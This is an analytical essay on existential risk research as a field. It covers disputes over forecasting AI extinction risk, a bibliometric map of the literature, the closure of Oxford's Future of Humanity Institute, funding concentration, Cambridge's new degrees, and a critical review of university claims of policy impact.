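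They consider three ways to justify an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. The first is to extrapolate from similar past events, but nothing similar has happened. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory, but nobody has a suitable theory of how technology and governments will develop. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgment. In the tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, while three-quarters of superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less.

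A good track record would not solve this problem, because exaggerated estimates of rare events barely affect ordinary scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. Their scores differ on average by roughly one part in ten thousand. Luck can easily hide so small a difference, so under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of identifying the better forecaster.

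That figure assumes that the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people in a tournament do, much of the luck would cancel out and the number would fall to about a hundred thousand. That is still impractical, so the argument holds. But it shows only that a track record can't rule out exaggeration, not that forecasters exaggerate. As a reason to think they do, Narayanan and Kapoor point to selection: people who fear AI may be more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions.

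They add that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer those from the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained forecasters outperform domain experts. The 2025 scores weaken that advice because the two groups did about equally well.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words such as "negligible". Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numbers let people see exactly where they disagree and what would change their minds. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the site's forecast of an invasion rose from 34 per cent in mid-December to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent in mid-February, while published commentary was divided on whether Russia would invade.

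The Ukraine example doesn't answer the objection about track records, because everyone soon found out whether Russia had invaded. Another of Hickman's examples makes the case better, though partly unintentionally. In it, someone puts the risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1 per cent chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely".

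The strongest reply came from Aryeh Englander, a reader of the original essay, who pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject such restrictions, which they say would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. Englander agreed that governments should look for policies that would help even if the danger were negligible, but thought the policies should also help if the danger were high.

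How much the uncertainty matters therefore depends on what a policy costs. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would remove a hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. At the AI experts' median of 3 per cent, it would save an expected 2.4 million of the 8 billion people now alive, at about $400 each. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, it would save about 300,000, at $3,300 each. Either figure would justify the programme. If the risk were one in a million, it would save 80 people at $12.5 million each, and the case would be much weaker. The case for a ban that cost trillions of dollars would depend far more on which estimate was right.

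This calculation also requires knowing how much of the risk the programme would remove, which no forecast of extinction can provide. Another reader of the essay noted that this is especially difficult for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. To estimate what a policy would add, a government would first have to estimate how much safety work the companies would have done anyway.

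## Whether the field's institutions can last

Disputes about definitions and probabilities may take decades to settle, and meanwhile the field needs institutions to employ researchers, publish their work and train their successors. The literature on existential risk is growing quickly, and Cambridge now offers degrees in the subject. But Oxford closed the field's best-known institute in April 2024, and a second Oxford institute, in a neighbouring field, closed in July 2025.

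### A map of the literature

The best evidence of growth comes from the review by Jehn and colleagues that also showed how loosely authors use the term "existential risk". In July 2024 they found 3,437 documents in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic publications. The count is that high because they searched full texts, where available, as well as titles and abstracts.

They sorted these by bibliographic coupling, which links two documents if their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. In an invented example, 400 documents in the set cite Bostrom's 2002 paper and only two cite a certain study of volcanic ash. Two papers that share only the Bostrom reference get a link of 1/400, while the two that share only the ash study get a link of 1/2. A program then groups documents that have unusually strong links to each other.

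About half the documents had too few references in common with the rest to join the main network. The team also voted to drop irrelevant clusters. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

| Cluster | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, classifications, ways to estimate risk, and the moral case for reducing it |
| Artificial intelligence | How AI might cause a catastrophe, doubts that it will, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
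| Climate change | How warming might become catastrophic, and the dangers of emergency responses |
| Governance | Concepts and models for governing global risks, with a lot on solar geoengineering |
| Pandemics | Lessons from Covid-19 and earlier outbreaks |
| Transhumanism | Whether altering human beings, for instance to make them more moral, would raise or lower the risk |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a disaster that blocks sunlight or wrecks infrastructure |
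| Risk management and mitigation | Preparing for crises that spread through connected systems |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in how people judge unprecedented dangers |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Possible uses and misuses of engineered organisms |

The field's output grew by roughly 23 per cent a year, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. It dipped in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers had dropped other subjects to work on Covid-19.

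Some of this growth comes from people outside the field. In many of the clusters, authors use existential risk as a talking point in work that is mainly about something else. The food security cluster is an exception, because its authors took their subject directly from the foundational works. The method maps what people read rather than whom they work with, so it can't show whether the authors would pass the co-authorship test.

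The most committed part of the literature depends on a small group of authors, who wrote most of the documents in the foundations and food security clusters. The two most prolific authors overall are Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and David Denkenberger, of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed everyone after a global catastrophe. Many of the others work, or worked, at those two organisations, at CSER or at the Future of Humanity Institute.

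About 60 per cent of the publications come from the United States and the United Kingdom. About three-quarters of the authors are men, judging by software that guesses gender from first names, and the ten most prolific authors include no women. Men make up about 85 per cent of authors in the food security cluster, and only the pandemics and biotechnology clusters come close to parity.

### What the counts miss

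The measured size of the literature depends heavily on which database is searched. For the same two terms, Sundaram and Mani found 455 and 131 documents in Scopus but only 244 and 76 in the Web of Science. The OpenAlex total is more than ten times the Web of Science total, partly because it includes documents that use a term once, deep in the text. The gap is much smaller after irrelevant documents are removed.

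The searches differ more in the size of the literature they found than in its pattern. Sundaram and Mani also found a steep rise in output from about 2010, and they attribute 64.8 per cent of the Scopus literature to authors in the United States and the United Kingdom. African authors contributed to 1.1 per cent. Both searches used English terms, which probably exaggerates the concentration, but Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focuses on these risks.

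A search for the field's own vocabulary misses relevant work by people who don't use it. Climate scientists have modelled nuclear winter for decades without calling it a global catastrophic risk, which helps explain why nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Research on ecological collapse and asteroids is largely missing too. The search even missed a study by Jehn and others on whether seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because they had no reason to mention global catastrophic risk in a technical paper.

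Coupling also creates gaps because it relies on reference lists, which OpenAlex sometimes records wrongly or not at all. The documents outside the main network included *Democratising Risk*, the field's best-known internal criticism, and *The Era of Global Risk*, a textbook. Jehn and colleagues found them only because they went through the discarded half by hand. The ten clusters are therefore a fair guide to what people who use the field's terms write about, but not to how much anyone knows about the dangers.

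### Established, but without a journal

Jehn and colleagues conclude that existential and global catastrophic risk research is "now firmly established as a research field". They also report that it has no journal of its own. *Futures* comes closest, but mainly for foundational work, while *AI & Society* fills that role for work on AI and on reasoning about risk. The few conferences, such as those at Stanford and Cambridge, are almost all in the United States or the United Kingdom.

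These findings are compatible, because a research field is less than a discipline and can exist without a journal. The word "firmly" is harder to accept, because it implies that the work could survive the loss of a funder or an institute, and a rising number of publications shows only that people are interested now. In reaching this verdict, the reviewers were also judging their own field. Kemp and Sundaram were among the nine authors, and Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main donors, paid for the work. None of this casts doubt on the counts, since the team published its data and code.

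The reviewers recommend more conferences, in more countries, and perhaps a journal that is free for both authors and readers. They also want regional research hubs, mentoring to bring in more women, workshops that bring the clusters together, and regular assessments of the evidence like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and the reviewers want more work on neglected subjects such as ecological collapse without reducing the work on AI.

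They are less sure about the journal than about the rest. The field may be too small to fill one, and its members might do better to publish in journals outside the field, where they would face objections from outsiders. Philosophers already do this. The publication list of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre that studied how to do the most good, includes papers on existential risk and the long-term future in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. I think this is better for now, because a specialist journal would draw many of its reviewers from the same few organisations as its authors. It helps less when someone's work combines volcanology, trade and politics, because they may struggle to find any journal whose reviewers can judge all of it.

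### Work that skips peer review

Much of the field's work never reaches a journal. Technical researchers on AI safety often publish on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 count in which only a small fraction of such research appeared in ordinary academic outlets. Sundaram and Mani add that colleagues share some work as Google Documents.

The philosopher David Thorstad, formerly of the Global Priorities Institute, has criticised effective altruists for relying on work that hasn't been peer reviewed. One worry is quality, since an author who posts an estimate on a forum doesn't have to satisfy a sceptical specialist first, and the figure may spread before anyone checks it. Academic search engines also don't pick up such posts, which Jehn and colleagues describe as "essentially lost" to everyone outside a few small communities. Thorstad's own criticisms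 of the case for reducing existential risk have appeared in *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, so journals will evidently print arguments about the field's central claims, including hostile ones.

The case for working outside journals is that reviewers are bad at judging very new subjects. Sandberg (2024), who joined the Future of Humanity Institute in its first months, makes this case from experience in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. When money was short in the early years, the researchers felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they sometimes worked on less important topics to pay the bills. With three salaried researchers besides the director, the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters in under two years. But Sandberg thinks its lasting contribution came from taking up subjects such as AI safety before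 they were respectable, which fits Currie's complaint that peer review rewards caution.

Forum posts do get criticism, often within hours. Commenters on one forum noticed that Cremer and Kemp had described Bostrom's surveillance proposal without the condition attached to it. But authors can ignore comments, and commenters tend to share the authors' assumptions. Authors should at least put any forum post that others rely on into a preprint archive, where outsiders can find and cite it. Jehn and colleagues suggest this, and also point to groups such as The Unjournal, which arrange expert reviews of papers without publishing a journal. Neither archiving posts nor getting these reviews would slow anyone down much.

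Skipping journals can also damage a research group's standing with its university. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, told the journalist Tom Ough that the "currency" of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

### How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

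Oxford opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. It had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. According to the closing statement on its website, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, after nineteen years.

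Oxford has said little about why it closed the institute. In a statement reprinted in Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university said that it regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided on the closure after doing so. It also acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

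The institute's staff blame the faculty's bureaucracy. They had a joke unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a Covid-19 forecasting project at the institute, wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. The university could not easily accept the grant, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, so the extension never happened.

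Other insiders put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before helping to set up CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Many of its offences were trivial, such as travelling without risk assessments or leaving the faculty to pay for a forgotten SIM card. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that one of the institute's failures was not investing enough in university politics.

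Both accounts can be true, since an impatient institute and a slow faculty would have made each other worse. In January 2023, after the freeze had begun, Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology. The resulting scandal came too late to explain the freeze. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom asked whether the email had influenced the closure, and says the university told him it had not.

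The institute was also an awkward fit for a philosophy faculty. Ough reports that it had outgrown the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline lay in another faculty. These problems are an argument for giving the field its own departments, because an interdisciplinary group housed in one discipline has to satisfy colleagues who may see little value in most of its work.

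The institute's short contracts made the freeze more damaging. It hired people for two or three years at a time and offered extensions to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Sandberg defends this as the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates, given how hard it is to dismiss anyone at Oxford. But such a group shrinks fast once it can't recruit. A group of 40 on three-year contracts, with no renewals or new staff, would lose about 13 people a year and have nobody left after three years. The faculty allowed some exceptions, but by June 2022 the institute's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

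The institute's AI governance team, by then its largest, left the university in 2021 and is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. The remaining staff considered leaving too, but they valued the connection with Oxford. They also considered moving to the physics faculty, but the transfer did not happen. Although the institute has closed, many former staff still work on its questions elsewhere, often on AI alone rather than on existential risk in general. Ord, for example, now works on AI governance at another Oxford school, and others went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

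Respectable publications were evidently not enough to keep the Global Priorities Institute open. In November 2024, Ough could still point to it as a "more academically legible" institute that had survived the same faculty. It published in leading journals, ran a summer fellowship, and sent young economists on to universities such as Stanford and MIT. It closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing notice gives no reason, so the closure can't be counted against Oxford.

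### A few large donors

The Future of Humanity Institute closed despite having generous donors. According to Sandberg, its main funders up to 2016 were the Oxford Martin School, endowed by James Martin (60 per cent), the reinsurance company Amlin (20 per cent) and private donors (20 per cent). The sums listed total about £4.2 million. Open Philanthropy then gave more than three times as much in two grants, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, but a large part of it went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze hiring.

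Amlin had paid the researchers to work on insurers' mathematical models, and Sandberg considers that work useful but not a natural fit. After 2018, the new money let them choose their own subjects. It also reduced their need to please academic reviewers, and so gave them less reason to produce the papers that the faculty valued. According to Ough, the institute asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press the university's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff say that the approach was badly received.

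Other groups have depended on a few donors from the start. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* records that the institute began in 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private philanthropists.

In 2022 the field seemed to have gained another very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist, was planning to give heavily to longtermist causes from a base in the Bahamas. Ough writes that for one summer half the people in the Oxford building that housed the institute and several effective altruist charities seemed to be travelling there and back. Late that year FTX collapsed, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The planned giving vanished, and the scandal tarnished everyone associated with it. The institute may have lost little money, since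 it was still under a fundraising freeze, but its reputation suffered when it badly needed support within the university.

A donor can also harm the field by changing its priorities in good faith. Large funders have moved towards AI, which they consider the most urgent danger, leaving less money for other risks. In 2025 ALLFED was cutting a large part of its programmes and appealed to the public for $800,000. A handful of people write most of the research on feeding the world after a catastrophe, and several of the most prolific work at ALLFED, so a few funding decisions could sharply shrink one of the ten clusters.

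Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home, which helps explain why the donors have so few rivals. The institute had none of these at the beginning. Public money is still within reach, since the European Research Council gave the institute €2 million for a project on how to make decisions under deep uncertainty. Sandberg advises anyone starting a similar institute to prioritize long-term money with few restrictions on the topic over a big grant.

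### Degrees and posts at Cambridge

CSER is now the largest test of whether a university will give the field a permanent place. Since November 2023 it has been part of the new Institute for Technology and Humanity (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023), which also houses two centres that work on AI. The institute's staff page, *Professor S. M. Amadae*, names Amadae as CSER's director in 2026.

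The most important change is that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge has started to teach. It advertised a one-year master's course, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, with a first intake in October 2025. The course covers the main concepts and methods, the ethical disputes, and how policy is made in practice. The university also promises to teach students about "the pitfalls of irresponsible practices", which is unusual in a course description and probably a response to the field's critics.

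The University of Cambridge also opened applications in September 2026 for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience that starts in October 2027. It takes three to four years full-time, and students present their work at CSER's weekly seminars or at events such as the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. On Krishnan's account, training successors matters more than any number of papers. The PhD may also help protect CSER from closure. Oxford could close the Future of Humanity Institute without cancelling a degree course because the institute's researchers had no duty to teach.

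The subject taught in these courses has no settled name. An earlier description from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used the phrase "emerging transdisciplinary field of ERS" (existential risk studies). The university's current page uses "global risk studies", and neither degree has "existential" in its title. A broader name may attract students and employers who would be put off by talk of extinction, but it also blurs the boundary with ordinary risk management.

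Posts are harder to establish than courses. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a staff list kept by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, includes Charlotte Hammer as Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Health Security), along with several research associates. Her teaching post has the field's name in its title, but it is not yet the professorial chair that Krishnan looks for. CSER has also continued to advertise fixed-term research jobs of the kind that made the Oxford institute vulnerable.

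Turner defines a discipline by the exchange of graduates between universities, so Cambridge can't create one on its own. The university suggests that its doctoral graduates might work for governments, charities, international organisations or consultancies, or apply for academic posts. Those who want an academic career will probably have to present themselves as specialists in public health, politics or computer science until other universities hire people to teach global risk.

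## What would count as evidence that research changed policy

Cambridge's new degrees may help the field survive, but they don't show that its research has changed what governments do. British universities have a strong reason to look for evidence of policy influence, because the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of their research, also grades its effects outside academia. Oxford's and Cambridge's REF submissions on existential risk contain some of the field's most detailed claims of influence, and readers can now compare several of those claims with later events.

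### Four levels of impact

People who say that research "had an impact on policy" can mean very different things. Suppose researchers urge a government to store food in case a volcanic eruption blocks the sun. They could succeed at four levels:

| Level | What it would mean here | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Ministers discuss a food reserve | Minutes, speeches, committee reports |
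| Adoption | Parliament passes a law requiring one | The text of the law |
| Implementation | Officials buy the grain and keep it dry | Budgets, audits, inspections |
| Risk reduction | Fewer people would starve after an eruption | Estimates of need, distribution drills, experience of smaller disasters |

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. If one in five of the dangers that officials discuss leads to a plan, half the plans get funded and half the funded plans work, only one in twenty of those dangers is reduced. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would have the same effect, so evidence that officials discussed a danger is weak evidence that the risk fell.

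The evidence in the table shows only that something happened. To credit the researchers, an investigator also needs to know what would have happened without their work (the counterfactual). For example, the government might have bought the grain anyway after a bad harvest.

### What the REF asks for

The 2021 rules, which appear in Sheffield Hallam University's *Guidance documents for impact case studies* (2019), define impact as any effect on or benefit to the economy, society, public policy, health, the environment or quality of life "beyond academia". Preventing harm or reducing risk qualifies, and so does a change in someone's awareness, so a university can earn credit for attention alone. Expert panels grade each case study by the reach and significance of the impact, and in 2021 these grades made up a quarter of a department's overall result. The December 2025 guidance for the next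 assessment keeps the same definition, according to a guide from UoD Library.

The rules include a counterfactual test. The research must have made a "distinct and material contribution", without which the impact would not have happened or would have been much smaller. If the panel thinks the research made no such contribution, the case study gets no grade. This standard is demanding, and better than the one many charities use.

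Other rules make the results less useful for judging how influential a field is. Universities choose their strongest examples and write the accounts that the panels judge. Two universities can claim the same impact if each contributed to it. The 2021 assessment counted only effects between August 2013 and December 2020, so a success that was reversed in 2021 could still earn full marks.

### From new skills to new bills

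CSER has also published its own advice on influencing governments, *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*. In it, Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes reject the idea that research has an impact only when it changes a law. Their indicators of impact range from a researcher gaining new skills, to a technology company adding a topic to its strategic agenda, to a new bill in Parliament.

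This scale is encouraging for a researcher who has never met an official, but it measures influence poorly. A new skill benefits the researcher and might never affect anyone in government. Even a bill is not adopted policy until a parliament passes it.

Rios Rojas and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes can't track their impact or claim credit for a result. Their checklist includes the question of what would have happened without the researcher's involvement. They also recommend adding a "latest status/final outcome" column to the spreadsheet in which CSER logged its policy work, presumably because it had recorded the staff's activities more fully than the results.

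### Why counts are not enough

*Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford submission on Nick Bostrom's research for the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), lists advisory roles, keynote speeches and dozens of interviews, and reports that a BBC article on the subject had 1.2 million readers in one day. These counts measure activity and attention rather than influence on policy. As evidence of policy influence, the submission describes how a Royal Society report from a meeting that Bostrom had advised reached a US presidential commission on bioethics. The supporting quotation from the commission includes the remark that its day had been "rich in input", but none of this evidence shows that the commission decided anything differently.

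A citation is weak evidence that research changed policy. It shows that the writer knew about a report, but they may have cited it to support a view they already held.

Counting experts' reports of success can overstate their influence. Suppose a department consults 40 experts about a new rule, 30 recommend it, and the department adopts it. Each of the 30 can truthfully report that they met officials and that the policy they asked for followed. That makes 30 reported successes, although no single expert made a difference, because officials would still have heard the same advice from the other 29. Counts can also be too low, since one private conversation might change a minister's mind and leave no record.

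### Judging one cause among several

Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without a particular paper, so they have developed ways to compare explanations within a single case. In process tracing, an investigator lists the possible causes of a decision and works out what evidence each would have left behind. If advice arrived after the decision, for example, the investigator can rule it out as a cause. If an early draft of a law contains an unusual phrase from a research paper, that is strong evidence that the paper influenced the draft.

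Evidence that research changed policy is stronger when it would be unlikely to appear without that influence. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50 per cent probability that a paper shaped a clause in a law. Copied wording might turn up in 60 per cent of cases where a paper shaped the clause and 5 per cent of cases where it didn't, so finding it would raise the probability to 92 per cent. A warm testimonial from a partner might turn up in 90 per cent of cases with influence and 60 per cent of cases without it, because people like to help their colleagues, so it would raise the probability only to 60 per cent.

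Contribution analysis, which the evaluator John Mayne developed, suits decisions with many causes. An evaluator lists the steps by which the research was supposed to lead to the result, looks for evidence of each, and checks what else could have caused the result. The usual conclusion is that the research was, or wasn't, one of the causes. This is often the most that the evidence can support, but it doesn't show how likely the result would have been without the research.

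*APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), written by a former member of a parliamentary group's secretariat, takes a rougher approach to both questions by giving each policy change an attribution score and a counterfactual score. Attribution is an organisation's share of all the outside work that went into the change, so the shares add up to 100 per cent. The counterfactual score is the chance that the change would not have happened without that organisation. If ten organisations each take one equal and indispensable step, each has an attribution of 10 per cent and a counterfactual score of 100 per cent. Each of the 30 experts who gave the same advice would have an attribution of about 3 per cent and a counterfactual score near zero.

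### The parliamentary group

The University of Cambridge's 2021 submission, *Existential Risk*, covers CSER's work and was assessed under philosophy. Its summary credits the centre's "research and lobbying activity" with getting governments and AI companies to pay more attention to existential risk and take measures against it. The university's public summary makes nearly the same claim without mentioning lobbying. The omission matters because the assessment is supposed to reward research, and good lobbying can sometimes succeed without research.

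One of the main claims of policy influence is that CSER researchers created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. According to the University of Cambridge, they acted on a recommendation in a 2018 paper that Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student, co-wrote under the supervision of CSER researchers. The evidence is a statement from the group's coordinator that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research.

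The published paper came too late to have prompted the group's creation, although the project behind it could have done so. According to a CSER announcement, Cambridge students created the group in October 2017 and launched it the following January, after a research project on how other countries represent future generations. In another announcement, CSER said it had "supported the formation" of the group, which is a more modest claim than having created it.

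The group very plausibly would not have existed without these people, but it is less clear whether it depended on their findings. Rios Rojas and colleagues recommend that organisers of such a group begin by writing a short paper or academic article to win support. If that happened here, the paper was partly a campaign tool. It is also missing from the submission's six research references, perhaps because the REF excludes research done solely by students. The only listed work on obligations to future generations is from 2019, after the group's launch.

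The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations is evidence only of attention from politicians. All-party groups can bring sympathetic politicians together, but they are informal and have no official status in Parliament. The group grew from 23 members in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021, according to weeatquince. By June 2022 it had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

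The group also proved fragile. In early 2024 the only person running its secretariat had a family emergency. There was no money to hire cover, and the group lost its registration that March. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025. Parallel Parliament's *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, updated to at least February 2026, lists an active group with the same purpose, first established in November 2017. But the inquiry into long-term policymaking, which Cambridge had cited as a sign of the group's influence, never published its report, and by December 2025 the near-final draft was out of date.

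The group's other successes also look smaller in hindsight. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, a recommendation to donors, lists the group's help with a proposed wellbeing bill in Scotland and a later commitment by the Scottish government. In 2021 the government planned to appoint a Future Generations Commissioner. By December 2025 it had consulted the public, who were divided about the post, but had not created it. weeatquince lowered the impact rating from medium to low and the attribution score from 95 to 45 per cent, because other organisations had kept campaigning. The counterfactual score stayed at 95 per cent.

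The impact rating for the group's work on national risk management fell from high to medium, with an attribution score of 50 per cent and a counterfactual score of 67 per cent. These are one insider's rough estimates, but they are more believable because the insider lowered their own scores, and few organisations check after five years whether a promise led to anything.

### The Future Generations Bill

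Cambridge also claimed that CSER had inspired the campaign for a Future Generations Bill, which would oblige public bodies to consider the interests of people not yet born. Lord Bird, the bill's sponsor, joined the parliamentary group as co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER the next month. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and the bill included some of the student paper's recommendations. According to the University of Cambridge, Bird confirmed that without the centre's work his campaign would not have started and the draft bill would not exist.

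Bird sponsored the bill, so he was well placed to know its origins, but he gave the House of Lords a different account in February 2022. According to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022), he said the bill had "started very much as an imitation" of the 2015 Welsh law on the wellbeing of future generations and also came from his wish to prevent poverty.

The two accounts could both be true, with Wales supplying the model and Cambridge supplying encouragement and drafting help. But the Welsh law makes it much harder to believe that the bill depended on CSER, since a politician who cared about future generations already had an example to copy. The best evidence would be Bird's notes and letters from before he visited Cambridge, along with a comparison of the Welsh law, the student paper and the bill's first draft. Any clause that appears in the paper and the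 draft but not in the Welsh law would be a good sign of CSER's influence.

The bill was never adopted. UK Parliament (2019) lists a first version from October 2019, and Bird tried again in January 2020. A later version passed its final reading in the Lords on 4 February 2022, and the campaign had the support of more than 70 MPs, according to FDSD, a foundation that worked on democracy and sustainable development. UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* (2022) records that this version went to the Commons but did not become law. Bird reintroduced the bill that July, and Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] 2022-23* lists that version as no longer under consideration.

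Because the REF counted only effects up to December 2020, the panel had no reason to consider whether Parliament later passed the bill. Inspiring a draft bill was a success by the university's standard, but for anyone concerned about existential risk it was a failed attempt that may have made some politicians more interested in the long term.

### Brussels and Helsinki

Cambridge claimed that its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which set out options for regulation. CSER had sent the Commission two written submissions and held extensive discussions with the Commission's group of expert advisers. The supporting evidence is a copy of CSER's advice, which does not show that anyone followed it.

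The dates of the submissions would be a simple test of influence, but the case study doesn't give them. The Commission invited responses to the White Paper after publishing it, so only advice that arrived earlier could have shaped the text. An investigator could then look for ideas in CSER's advice that were missing from earlier drafts but appeared in the final version. The Commission's own expert group is the obvious alternative source of any such ideas, since its members were advising on the same subject. The White Paper was a step towards policy, not a law. The Commission followed it with a proposal for the EU's AI Act in 2021, but showing that CSER's advice influenced the proposal would take separate evidence. As it stands, the submission shows that CSER had access to people working on policy.

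One claim is that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report called *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*. Commissioning a report on a danger shows that a government is paying attention to it. But the only evidence that CSER inspired the decision is a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University, not from the officials who made it.

A strong rival explanation is that the Finnish government's interest came through Oxford, since the report was published in 2017 by the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford group that worked with the Future of Humanity Institute. An email from the foreign ministry explaining why it wanted the report would be better evidence than any number of testimonials from academics. Cambridge offered no evidence that Finland changed a policy because of the report, and a report can go unused for years.

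### OpenAI's delayed release

In February 2018 researchers from CSER, Oxford, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which suggested that AI researchers should sometimes assess the risks of their work before publishing it and take more care over what they release. A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse. Cambridge presented this as OpenAI beginning to follow the report's recommendation.

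If the claim is right, this is the most substantial effect in the submission, because a company put the recommendation into practice, although no government was involved. The timing and the reason OpenAI gave are both consistent with the claim. However, the testimonial offered as evidence comes from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that later worked with CSER on publication norms, not from anyone at OpenAI.

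The report's 26 authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, and its first author, Miles Brundage, moved there from Oxford later in 2018. The idea could therefore have come from OpenAI as easily as from the report. The workshop and the writing may still have helped them develop the idea and defend it to colleagues. That would make CSER one contributor among several, and it is hard to say whether OpenAI would have released GPT-2 in full without CSER's contribution.

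The delay lasted nine months. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after publishing progressively larger versions and looking for signs of misuse. It never published the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4, which someone would need to run those models independently, but it also had commercial reasons for keeping them. Holding models back has not become a general norm. Other companies, including Meta, have since released the weights of far more capable models than GPT-2, and OpenAI released some of its own in 2025.

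The recommendation to assess risks first has lasted better. Leading AI companies now routinely test major models for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results. The 2018 report was an early argument for such caution, but the companies have also had to respond to governments, customers and their own employees.

### The other claims and the testimonials

Cambridge's remaining claims are mostly about access and the growth of the field. CSER staff attended invitation-only policy conferences, contributed to United Nations meetings on autonomous and biological weapons, and advised organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned two reports from CSER, and the submission cites those reports as evidence. These activities might have influenced someone, but the submission doesn't identify a decision that would have gone differently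 without them.

In May 2014 the economist Partha Dasgupta, who later chaired CSER's management board, co-organised a workshop at the Vatican and urged Pope Francis to speak about climate change. A Vatican report followed in April 2015, and a month later the Pope completed *Laudato si'*, his encyclical on the environment. The University of Cambridge claimed only that the report "partly informed" the encyclical, which is suitably cautious. But CSER's first postdoctoral researchers didn't start until September 2015, so the credit belongs more to Dasgupta than to the centre. The example is also an odd one for a submission which asserts that research by CSER's philosophers made all the selected impacts possible.

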